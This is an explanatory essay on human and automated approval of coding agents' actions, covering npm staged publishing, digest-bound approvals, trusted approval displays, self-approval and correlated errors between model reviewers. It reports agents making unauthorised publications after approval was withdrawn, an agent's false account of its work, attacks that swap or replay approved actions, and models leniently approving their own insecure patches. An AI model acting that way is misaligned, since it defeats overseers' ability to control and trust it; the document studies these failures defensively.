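A deployment environment is a named destination, such as "production", with its own rules and secrets. When a job refers to an environment, GitHub pauses the job until it satisfies that environment's rules. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a project can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and one approval is enough. Reviewers need only read access to the repository. If a reviewer approves the job and it meets the other rules, it continues and can read the environment's secrets. If a reviewer rejects it, the workflow fails.

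Maintainers can use an environment to restrict which branches a deployment comes from, so that a job started from the agent's side branch never receives the publishing key. Safe outputs, by contrast, check where a proposal is going. The reviewer can also consider whether this is a good time to deploy, which nobody could have known when the agent wrote its pull request. If maintainers want time to notice a problem, they can delay a deployment by up to 30 days.

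Some defaults are weaker than the names of the settings suggest. One setting limits deployments to protected branches, but it lets every branch deploy if the project has no branch protection rules, which is the opposite of a fail-safe default. Administrators can also bypass the rules and force a deployment unless the environment forbids it.

A listed reviewer who starts a deployment can also approve it, unless the maintainers have prohibited self-review. GitHub added the option to prohibit it in October 2023 (*Actions*, 2023). On the Free, Pro and Team plans, required reviewers work only in public repositories (GitHub, *Reviewing deployments*), so a small company with private code may have to pay for a higher plan or do without them. An outside service can also approve deployments automatically through a feature in public preview, so a rule that holds back a deployment doesn't always involve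 a person.

The reviewer approves a job. If that job both builds and publishes the package, the reviewer decides before the finished files exist. A library that the build downloads, or a fault in the build script, could then add something that wasn't in the code the maintainers read.

Staged publication is a feature of npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, which GitHub owns. It lets a maintainer decide whether to release a version after it has been built. Normally, the publishing command immediately makes a new version available to everyone. Under the procedure in npm's *Staged publishing*, the command puts the version in a queue instead. A maintainer can download and inspect the archive, then approve or reject the version. Either decision requires two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity besides the usual login. Adding a version to the queue doesn't require 2FA,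 so an automated job can do it at night and a maintainer can review the version in the morning.

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) announced the general release of staged publishing in May. It says the feature is meant to prove that a person is present at every publication, even one that an automated job started. InfoQ (2026) reports that maintainers can restrict such a job to staging. They do this through trusted publishing, in which npm recognises the job by its identity, so the project doesn't have to store a long-lived key. An attacker who took over the build job could then add versions to the staging queue, but couldn't use the job's permission to release them to users.

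This gate lets the maintainer catch problems introduced during the build, because the archive in the queue is the one that npm will publish. Neither the agent's declaration nor the approval of a deployment job allows this. But npm verifies only that an authorised person approved the version, not that they inspected its contents. Its guide doesn't require a second maintainer, so the person who staged a version can also approve it. A deployment environment can prohibit self-approval, so a project that wants both a second person and an inspection of the final files can use both gates.

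npm is also gradually introducing batches, in which a maintainer can approve up to 100 versions of different packages with a single 2FA challenge. The confirmation page lists every name and version. This saves a good deal of work for someone who looks after many small packages, but probably few people will inspect 100 archives first. If some approvals in a batch fail, npm doesn't withdraw the versions that succeeded, so packages that depend on one another could reach users in a combination that nobody tested.

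Staging a new package on npm makes its name public before the release is approved. npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder, numbered 0.0.0-stage, and hides only the staged version and its contents until approval. This doesn't require 2FA, so staging a package could reveal a product that the project hasn't announced.

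## Binding an approval to what is carried out

When a maintainer approves version 2.4 in npm's queue, npm publishes the same archive that the maintainer could inspect. Many approvals of agents' actions lack such a tie. A person reads a description at one moment, and a program carries something out later, perhaps a second later, perhaps the next morning. What runs can differ from what the person approved in four ways:

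- The content changes. A maintainer approves a release script at six o'clock, the agent edits it at seven, and the edited script runs at eight.
- Someone uses the approval again. The maintainer meant to allow one release, but the approval stays valid and the agent presents it for another release a week later.
- The description doesn't match the effect. The agent asks to email a report to the maintainers, and the message also goes to an address that the description leaves out.
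- Circumstances change. The maintainer learns of a flaw in version 2.4 and withdraws the approval, but the publishing job has already read it and goes ahead.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about such failures in three agent products. The vendors have fixed all of the failures. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval didn't cover, although nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts behind it had changed, for example because a script had been rewritten. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the counts are a poor guide to how common each kind of failure is elsewhere.

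An agent's action can differ from what was approved without any deception. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) gave Claude Code permission to run one exact commit command in a project whose settings add every modified file to each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit not mentioned in the approval. Wang set up the project to make this possible, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary projects. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for a related failure, in which an approved call has a different effect because the surrounding state has changed. For example, a request to delete all accounts that match a search may delete more accounts at noon than it would have at nine.

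### From an exact intent to a receipt

The remedy is for the approver to accept one fully specified action and for the program that executes it to check that nothing has changed. As UT Austin's lecture slides put it, "Approval binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." The procedure, adapted from the slides to the package agent, has seven steps.

1. Prepare an intent, a record that gives every detail of the action and the conditions it depends on.
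2. Compute a digest of the intent. A digest is a short string calculated from data of any length, by a function for which nobody can in practice find two inputs with the same result.
3. Show the intent to the approver.
4. Record the approval, with the digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a random value that works only once. The slides set the expiry at 15 minutes.
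5. Just before execution, compute the digest again, and check the expiry and the conditions.
6. Mark the nonce as used and execute the action.
7. Write a receipt with the approval, the conditions checked, the identifiers that the outside service returned and the effects observed.

The intent for version 2.4 might look like this, with an invented and shortened digest for the archive:

```
{"operation": "publish", "package": "parser", "version": "2.4", "archive_sha256": "4b1f...09c2", "preconditions": {"tests_passed": true, "version_already_published": false}}
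```

Suppose the parser rejects a file if `size > limit`, and after the approval somebody changes the `>` to `<`. The new archive has a different digest. The executor puts that digest into the intent and recomputes the intent's own digest, which no longer matches the one in the approval, so it refuses to publish. Even a one-character change produces a very different digest. Under SHA-256, the function named in the intent, the digest of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. The comparison treats all changes alike, so correcting a spelling mistake in a comment would also void the approval.

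UT Austin recommends that a refusal be returned with the reason, the current state and a proposed new intent, so that the approver can decide again quickly. The executor must treat an unavailable approver as a refusal. The receipt lets someone compare the result with the registry instead of relying on the agent's account, which was false in the Replit incident.

### Altered files and reused approvals

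The executor has to compute the archive's digest from the actual file. If it only rereads the old digest recorded in the intent, an altered archive passes. Jing's first implementation had this defect. In a test with a decoy file, two of seven ways of altering an approved action led to the decoy's deletion. After the repair, none of the seven altered actions ran.

Jing's benchmark compares two versions of the system that differ only in whether they check the file's bytes again at execution. Adding this check raised the number of post-approval attacks blocked from 19 to 28 out of 31 (61.3% to 90.3%).

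Another defect let the agent reuse approvals. The system blocked 77.8% of replays at first, and 100% after each approval was limited to one use. A reused approval appeared in the records as an ordinary "allow", so Jing found the defect only by executing the same approval twice. The executor now records each use itself, so a used approval can't remain valid because a later bookkeeping step failed. The benchmark itself had exposed both defects, so new attacks might succeed more often.

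Single-use approvals cause a problem when a reply gets lost. If the registry publishes version 2.4 but its confirmation never arrives, the agent can't tell whether to try again. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product manager Vivek Vuppala suggests that an identical retry from the same caller should return the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) likewise ties each approval to one execution and claims it before the first step that has an effect, so presenting the approval again doesn't authorize another execution.

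Common agent frameworks often lack these protections. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten of them. Of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding could be tested, three kept the approved action fixed, one did so only partly, and four allowed changes after approval. In five mechanisms, an approval worked a second time if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run. Developers who know about these gaps can add the missing checks.

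### A display that the agent does not write

People can't tell from a digest what action it represents, so they decide from the text beside the approve button, which the agent writes in many systems. If that text is wrong, the procedure will work as designed and still execute an action the approver didn't understand.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) defines a property called consent integrity, modelled on the digital-signature rule "what you see is what you sign". A trusted program outside the agent must generate the approval display from the real action and highlight facts that matter for security, such as network destinations and irreversible deletions. The agent must not be able to alter the display or answer the approval request, and only the displayed action may run under the approval.

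Banks and makers of cryptocurrency hardware wallets have a simpler version of this problem, because an amount and a payee are easy to show. A computer command may be much harder to interpret. Weng's prototype marks a command as "uninspectable" when it can't determine the command's effects, and prompts the user about it.

The prototype refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval, which Weng presents as a demonstration that the digest check works. The display was harder to get right. The prototype flagged 90.0% of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary tools. The other 10.0% all used a tool on its trusted list and went through without a prompt. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 normal example commands as uninspectable, mostly because the tool wasn't on the list. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more misuse through. Weng also assumed that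 every action passes through the prototype and that the agent can't interfere with the display, but built neither protection.

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a trusted display helps an approver. Their gateway runs on a separate computer, converts each tool call into a standard description, shows the approver a card made from that description and executes the stored call. They replayed 609 pairs of a legitimate task and an attack from the AgentDojo benchmark. In each replay, the agent described the legitimate action but requested the attack. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the card and 3% of the time when the gateway produced it. The attacks that succeeded against the gateway's card all used effects that the policy allowed without approval.

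The approver in that test was a program that compared the whole card with the task and never missed a difference, so 3% is a best case. The card also included the agent's own explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. With a simulated approver that accepted the explanation as true, the trusted card made no difference, and 54% of attacks still succeeded. Removing the box reduced the success rate to 5%.

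Kodathala and colleagues then gave the choice to 15 language models. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card and none when they saw the description. But in 88 of those 103 refusals, the models objected to placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real message bodies. Without those refusals, the rate would have been 2%. The tests involved no human approvers, so they can't show how often a person would notice the same discrepancies.

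### Authority at the moment of commitment

A withdrawn approval can pass every check on content, because the archive, version number and digest are unchanged and only the maintainer's decision is different. Santos-Grueiro therefore proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that makes a lasting change confirms, in the same indivisible step, that the change is authorised. If the check happened even a moment earlier, the approval could be withdrawn before the change was made.

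The service looks for one complete justification. It must contain an approval that is still live, facts that are still current, any earlier steps that had to finish first, an exact match with the requested effect, and a route to execution that nobody has cancelled. If J stands for a justification and k for one of these five conditions, the rule is

∃J ∀k: J satisfies k.

The easier test, ∀k ∃J, only requires that each condition hold for some justification, so it can pass even if no single justification meets them all. Suppose one maintainer approves publication while the main branch is at revision 7. The branch then moves to revision 8, and a second maintainer approves publishing that revision but later withdraws the approval. A service that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current revision will find both, although nobody now approves publishing revision 8.

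If a separate service stores the approvals, the registry can't check them and publish in one step. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permit for the exact effect. The registry uses up the reservation in the same step as it makes the change. If someone withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, the registry may still make the change until the reservation expires. A shorter expiry time reduces this delay, but more legitimate actions then miss the deadline.

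Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice, without enforcement, when an approval no longer applies. The agents were instructed to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In each of 18 tasks, somebody withdrew the approval or altered a relevant fact while the agent was working. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorised change.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change |
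|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. In 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, the agent's tools couldn't have revealed the change, so the first column mostly measures missing information rather than disobedience. A notice helps, but a withdrawal can come after the agent last looks. There were no unauthorised changes with commit-time checks, which follows from the design because the check and the scoring used the same rule.

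A second test used the coding agent OpenHands to fix bugs and publish the results. The owner withdrew the agent's approval to publish to production after the agent had read it. A publishing service that checked only the files accepted all 12 publications from GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5. In 12 further runs, a service that also checked the approval accepted none. In 11 of those runs, the agents used a separately approved staging area that the instructions named as a fallback. The code passed its tests in every case, so a benchmark that counted finished work would have scored the 12 unauthorised publications as successes. Compared with a simpler program that made the same checks, the software that selected a justification added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds.

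### Proof that the agent cannot produce

An agent that can type "yes" into the chat, or write to the file that stores approvals, can approve its own actions. The digest then offers no protection, because it ties the action to the agent's own decision. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if it names exactly what will run and a compromised agent couldn't have produced it.

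Even an agent that sincerely asks for approval can accept inadequate proof of it. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from the study *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, in the same conversation, and that person wasn't the owner.

| Proof of approval | Can a compromised agent produce it? | Does it name the exact action? |
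|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | Yes, if it can write there | No |
| One-time code passed through the agent | No, but it can use the code for another action | No |
| Trusted dialog on the agent's computer | Only by taking over that computer | Yes |
| Passkey signature over the digest | No, if the key is on another device | Yes |

A passkey is a secret key that stays on a person's device, such as a phone, and signs only after a check such as a fingerprint or PIN. If the signed data includes the digest, anyone with the matching public key can later verify which action that device approved. European payment rules similarly require the code that authorises a remote payment to depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

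In scripted attacks, passkey-signed approvals that weren't tied to a particular action let through every altered or reused request. The full design blocked them all. Moving the approval from a trusted dialog on the agent's own computer to a phone made no measurable difference, but the attacks never took over that computer's display, which is when a separate phone should help.

With a passkey, the device signs a digest without displaying what it stands for, so the approver still depends on the page to show the action accurately. The agent must also be unable to register a key in the approver's name. Vuppala suggests an ordinary signed-in session for routine requests and a passkey or biometric check for riskier ones, which seems sensible because every extra check takes up the approver's time.

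### More exact approvals, more requests?

If each approval covers one exact action, a maintainer who used to click "always allow" may have to answer a request for every release, and may stop reading them. Weng's 87.0% is weak evidence for this worry, because those prompts came from commands that the prototype couldn't interpret and would have prompted for with or without a digest. Weng's examples also come from more than 6,500 tools, whereas an agent probably uses a few common ones most of the time.

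Exact binding adds approval requests, partly because an approval no longer covers later actions of the same kind. UT Austin limits the burden by requiring exact approval only for serious outside effects, such as emails and deployments. Reading files and running tests need no approval, a draft pull request needs only a notice, and destructive actions need two people or an emergency procedure. A single intent can also list everything in a release, so one decision covers the archive and its announcement.

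An approver can also grant a limited standing permission. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes permissions broader than a single use but narrower than "Always Allow". In Kodathala and colleagues' design, an approver can allow similar actions up to a set amount, number of uses and expiry time, but the recipients stay fixed. They tested this option with attacks that tried to extend an earlier permission to a new recipient. With a fairly attentive simulated approver, the option reduced the attacks' success rate from 20% to zero. With a careless one, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

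The other source of extra requests is a change that voids an approval already given. Santos-Grueiro had 16 programs try to change the same record at once, each with authority tied to the record's current version. The first change created a new version, so the other 15 failed. Conditions can also be broader than necessary. In one set of tests, conditions tied to a counter for the whole service blocked nine harmless changes, while narrower conditions allowed all nine.

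An operator can avoid some repeat approval requests by listing as conditions only the facts that the decision depends on. Approval to publish version 2.4 should depend on the archive and on whether that version number is still free, but a new bug report about the documentation needn't void it. A report of a security flaw in the parser probably should void it, and whoever writes the conditions has to foresee that.

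## When agents or their overseers approve their own work

An approval protects nobody if the package agent gave it to itself, even if it names one exact archive, expires after 15 minutes and works only once. Self-approval means approval by the party that produced the work, or by one that isn't independent of that party. The obvious case is an agent that answers its own permission request. Other cases are easier to overlook because the record has two different names, and a program that only counts names will accept them.

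### Rules made for clerks and missile crews

Banks call their version of separation of duties "maker-checker". One employee, the maker, enters a payment, and another, the checker, has to confirm it before the money moves. The arrangement depends on several conditions that people rarely write down, since human staff usually meet them:

- The maker and the checker decide separately.
- The checker can recognise a fault, and doesn't tend to overlook the same faults as the maker.
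- The checker has no reason of their own to want the payment to go through.
- Neither of them can change the rule or the list of people who may check.

The US Air Force's written rule for critical weapons requires two people, each able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure by the other. Someone who doesn't understand the procedure can't serve as the second person.

Clark and Wilson turned commercial practice into rules for computers in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems of the time mostly guarded secrets, whereas companies worried more about fraud and error in their records. In Clark and Wilson's model, employees can change important data only by running certified programs. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data, and no one may run a program they certified.

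The list must also divide sensitive processes among several people. When a company buys something, for example, different people should authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. Someone who did all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson accepted that employees who conspire can defeat this. They suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that nobody can count on being assigned with an accomplice.

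Separation of duties can be static or dynamic. Under static separation, an account that may write changes can never approve any. Under dynamic separation, an account may do both, but it may not approve a change it wrote. Nash and Poland described a dynamic policy from commercial practice that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria could not implement by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which enforced a sensible separation of duties but met neither those criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

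A dynamic rule needs a record of who did what to each item, because fixed permissions don't contain that information. Software projects mostly have to use dynamic separation for their maintainers, who both write and review code. Static separation suits the package agent better. The agent doesn't need to approve anything, so its account should never have that right. However, this only stops one account from approving, and somebody still has to decide which other parties are independent of the agent.

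### Five forms of self-approval

| Who approves the package agent's change | What is missing |
|---|---|
| The agent itself | A second party |
| Another instance of the same model | A checker with different blind spots |
| A second agent, whose changes the package agent approves in turn | A checker with nothing to gain from approving |
| The person who asked for the change | A check on that person's own judgement |
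| A policy gate whose rules the agent can edit | A rule outside the agent's control |

When an agent approves its own action, the approval adds no information, because the agent had already decided to act. Wu and colleagues likewise concluded from the YoloFS runs that someone other than the agent should judge the effects of its actions.

Another instance of a model is a separate run of it, with its own conversation. Both runs use the same weights, the numbers set during training, so a fact the model never learned is missing from both. How much this matters depends on the kind of fault and has to be measured.

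Two agents that approve each other's work can satisfy a dynamic rule every time, because each change has a different author and approver. If the operator scores both agents on finished tasks, each benefits when the other is lenient. They may then trade lenient approvals, a pattern that shows up only across many changes. Choosing approvers at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested for employees, makes it harder for an agent to count on leniency in return, but this helps much less if every agent in the pool runs the same model.

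The person who asked for a change can be a good reviewer of the agent's work. If a maintainer asks the package agent to fix a crash and the agent also deletes an unrelated file, the maintainer may well notice. But if the maintainer wrongly believes that the parser needs no limit on file size and asks the agent to remove the limit, the maintainer will find on review that the agent did exactly as requested. A malicious maintainer could also make both decisions alone, by having the agent write a security hole and then approving it as though somebody else had written it.

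In the remaining form, the gate may work perfectly, but the agent chooses the rules that the gate applies. This is why Codex and Claude Code protect their own configuration and Progent requires approval before a model expands its policy.

### Whose approval counts on GitHub

A GitHub project can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. GitHub has had to refine these rules as programs write and review more of the code.

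Ordinary automation let users approve their own work before coding agents did. A user could open a pull request, have GitHub Actions approve it, and merge it without anyone else reviewing it. In 2022, GitHub added a setting that stops such approvals from counting towards required reviews. To avoid breaking existing workflows, GitHub still counted these approvals by default, so an organisation's administrator had to change the setting.

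GitHub in effect treats Copilot and the person who asks it for a change as one party. Copilot opens the pull request, so a rule that looks only at the author's account would let that person approve it. Under the 2025 wording of GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, people could not approve pull requests that they had initiated by assigning an issue to Copilot. Under the current rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, their approval doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer must approve.

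This protects only repositories that require approvals. A sole maintainer who requires one approval can't supply it for Copilot's changes, and may be tempted to drop the requirement.

Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count towards the required number too, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. By default, Copilot's reviews are comments that don't count. An enterprise or organisation can forbid Copilot's approvals for all its repositories, and a repository's administrators can limit them to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval just as they cancel a person's, so it covers only the code that Copilot reviewed. The feature is still in public preview.

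GitHub doesn't say, in this announcement or in its guide to Copilot's reviews, whether Copilot's approval can count when Copilot wrote the change. It does want Copilot to review such changes. In August, GitHub (2026) extended full automatic reviews to pull requests from Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent), which had previously received only a limited review.

If Copilot's approval counts, a project that requires one approval could merge a change that one person requested and Copilot both wrote and approved. No second person would have to read the change, even though GitHub discounts the requester's own approval so that someone else will. Administrators who want to ensure that a second person reviews changes can leave Copilot's approvals off or require two approvals.

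GitHub's guide says that people can read replies to Copilot's review comments but Copilot can't. An agent that wrote the change therefore can't use replies to argue Copilot out of an objection. However, Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. This lets whoever writes a change, including an agent, alter the standards for its review. If administrators leave the instruction files off the list of paths that Copilot may approve, a person should have to approve any change to them.

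### How much a second approver adds

Suppose each of two approvers misses a share p of faulty changes, and a faulty change gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, a share p² gets through. If their misses are correlated, with a coefficient ρ, the share is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

This follows from the definition of correlation. For two events that each have probability p, ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where q is the probability that both happen.

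For illustration, if two approvers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, the share rises to 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%. Each approver then misses 68% of the faults the other missed, compared with 20% if they were independent.

| Correlation ρ | Faults that both approvers miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% |
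| 0.6 | 13.6% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% |
| 1 | 20% |

A less accurate approver can therefore be the better choice for the second position. If it misses 40% of faults, but independently of the first approver, the two together miss 8%. With a second approver that misses half as many faults but is more similar to the first, they miss 13.6%.

Two independent approvers catch more faults than two whose errors are correlated, but they also block more sound changes. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound changes and a single refusal is enough to stop one, independent approvers stop 9.75% of sound changes. If their wrong refusals are correlated at ρ = 0.6, the pair stops about 6.9%.

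The formula describes an average over many faults, but an attacker doesn't choose faults at random. An attacker who finds text that misleads one model can plant it repeatedly. If both approvers run that model, the text will probably mislead both, even if ρ is low for ordinary mistakes.

### Models judging their own work

Early evidence that models favour their own output came from news summaries. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person, with authorship hidden. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89%.

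All three models favoured their own summaries in these comparisons. Better writing by one model can't explain the whole effect. If models A and B agreed about quality, A's preference for its own summary over B's and B's preference for its own over A's would add up to 1, but they added up to more than 1.

GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of other authors 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models favoured those summaries more strongly. These are old models, and choosing between two summaries is partly a matter of taste, whereas an approver of code usually has to decide whether something is wrong.

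In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk. The conditions differed mainly in where the code or action appeared. In the baseline, the user presented it in a fresh conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own previous answer, or the model produced and rated it within a single answer.

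Khullar and colleagues checked the model's ratings of patches to real software projects against the projects' tests. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patch that passes the tests gets a higher rating than one that fails. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in its previous answer, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one answer. Ratings rose most for the faulty patches, which an approver needs to catch.

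Models were also more lenient in security reviews of their own work. In one test, the researchers planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches, then asked the models whether to approve them. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 right after disclosing them itself. Large swings in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

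More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. In a fresh conversation, ratings typically stayed within half a point out of 10 whether the researchers told the model that it had written the patch or that another model had. Panickssery and colleagues had found a stronger effect. In one of their two collections, swapping the author labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Labels may matter more when a model chooses between two similar texts than when it scores one piece of code.

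In the patch test, the bias mostly disappeared and AUROC returned to 0.99 when a different model had written the code, even if the code appeared in the position of the judge's own answer. A reviewing model may therefore do very well when a developer tests it on stored examples, then do worse when it is deployed to review its own work.

Some researchers worry that copies of a scheming model might deliberately cover for one another. Khullar and colleagues point out that self-attribution bias has a similar effect in models that are very unlikely to be scheming. However, their tests were simple and didn't include the long, many-step sessions in which the package agent would work.

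### Different models with similar mistakes

A project could avoid this bias by using another company's model as the approver, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. They built on an older measure called error consistency:

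k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. For two approvers with the same accuracy, k equals the ρ in the formula for missed faults. Goel and colleagues refined this measure for multiple-choice questions, where two models can also be wrong in different ways.

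The researchers then had nine models judge free-text answers to exam questions without an answer key. The answers came from 39 models, whose accuracy the researchers measured with a multiple-choice version of the same 8,707 questions. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflected real differences in accuracy, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it.

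For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51%, compared with 41% for the small Qwen model). Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so more capable models won't necessarily make better pairs of approvers.

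Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger dataset of 349 models, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they shared neither.

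This 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't show how often both fail on the same question, so it shouldn't be put into the formula as ρ = 0.6. Some of the agreement may also come from the questions, because models with little else in common can choose the same plausible wrong option.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset comes closer to measuring ρ. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers treated the difference between a model's rating and a human's as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may be too high, because any mistake in the human's rating becomes part of both models' errors.

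Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges and found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for judging and keeping it out of the systems it judges, but cautions that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias.

These results come from exam questions and job applications, and from older models. They are good evidence that two models from different companies aren't fully independent, but they don't give a value of ρ for approving code or an agent's actions.

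### Whether a fresh instance is independent enough

A developer might object that these requirements for the second approver are too strict, since a fresh instance of the same model could do the job. The fresh instance hasn't seen the author's conversation. The developer can tell it to look for faults instead of fixing the bug, and can give it the test results and the original request instead of the author's summary. It also costs little to run and is always available.

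Good evidence supports this view. Khullar and colleagues got their AUROC of 0.99 when models rated their own patches in a fresh conversation. These models separated good patches from bad ones about as well as a different model did. Khullar and colleagues say the failures they found are relatively easy to avoid by moving the material to a new context.

Changing the task can also help. In AuthBench, it helped to have models list permissions first and check them afterwards. Inputs may matter even more. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, models refused far more attacks when they saw a trusted description of the action instead of the agent's own description.

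But Khullar and colleagues' test of correctness covered faults that make a project's tests fail, and those tests wouldn't necessarily reveal a security hole. If the model has learned that an unsafe function is safe, the instance that writes the code will use it and a fresh instance will probably accept it. Giving the reviewer separate inputs also has a limit, because the reviewer has to read the changed code. If the package agent copied planted text from a bug report into a code comment, the fresh instance will read that text too.

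A fresh instance is therefore a reasonable check on mistakes that arise during the author's work, such as a misread instruction, a confused branch name or attachment to a bad plan. It is poor at catching problems caused by gaps in the model's knowledge or by attacks designed for that model. It may well be enough for a draft pull request that a maintainer will read anyway. Before the project publishes version 2.4, an approver with a different source of judgement, such as a person, should also have to agree. A security scanner that uses fixed rules could help that person.

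A project can also measure the overlap between its own approvers by having both judge, say, 100 faulty changes that the agent produced. Suppose each approver misses 20 and both miss the same 14. The formula then gives ρ = (0.14 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.63, so the second approver adds much less than its own accuracy suggests. The faults should be the agent's own because Khullar and colleagues found that borrowed examples can make a reviewer look better than it is. With only 100 faults, the estimate would be rough.

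### A two-person rule in European law

The EU's AI Act requires people, rather than models, to confirm the results of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that match faces on a camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

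The rule doesn't apply to coding agents, or to systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive it as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong identification can do great harm.

The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

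Requiring two people to check a match separately should prevent one from approving the other's decision without checking it, but it doesn't make their errors independent. Both start from a match the system proposed, and both may compare the same blurred image with the same photograph. If the suspect closely resembles somebody else, both can make the same mistake.

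## People and models as approvers

Two people can confirm a match, as Europe's rule requires, without looking at it closely. Coding agents need people's attention far more often. When the package agent asks to install a library that isn't in the dependency file, a person or a model has to approve or refuse the request, and researchers, developers and AI companies disagree about who should decide.

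### Three answers and what they assume

Some researchers want only fixed rules to grant authority. Bhattarai and Vu, for example, keep language models out of their authorisation function. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, comes close to this view. Michael and Roesner favour deterministic enforcement there because a model that enforces a policy is unpredictable and remains open to planted instructions. They do not object to human approval, and they count a user's own yes or no as deterministic enforcement.

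Many developers want a person to decide on consequential actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. When an agent asks to delete a file, one interviewee asks why and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand. Another would personally make any change to system settings. npm similarly requires a maintainer to prove their identity before a staged version is released.

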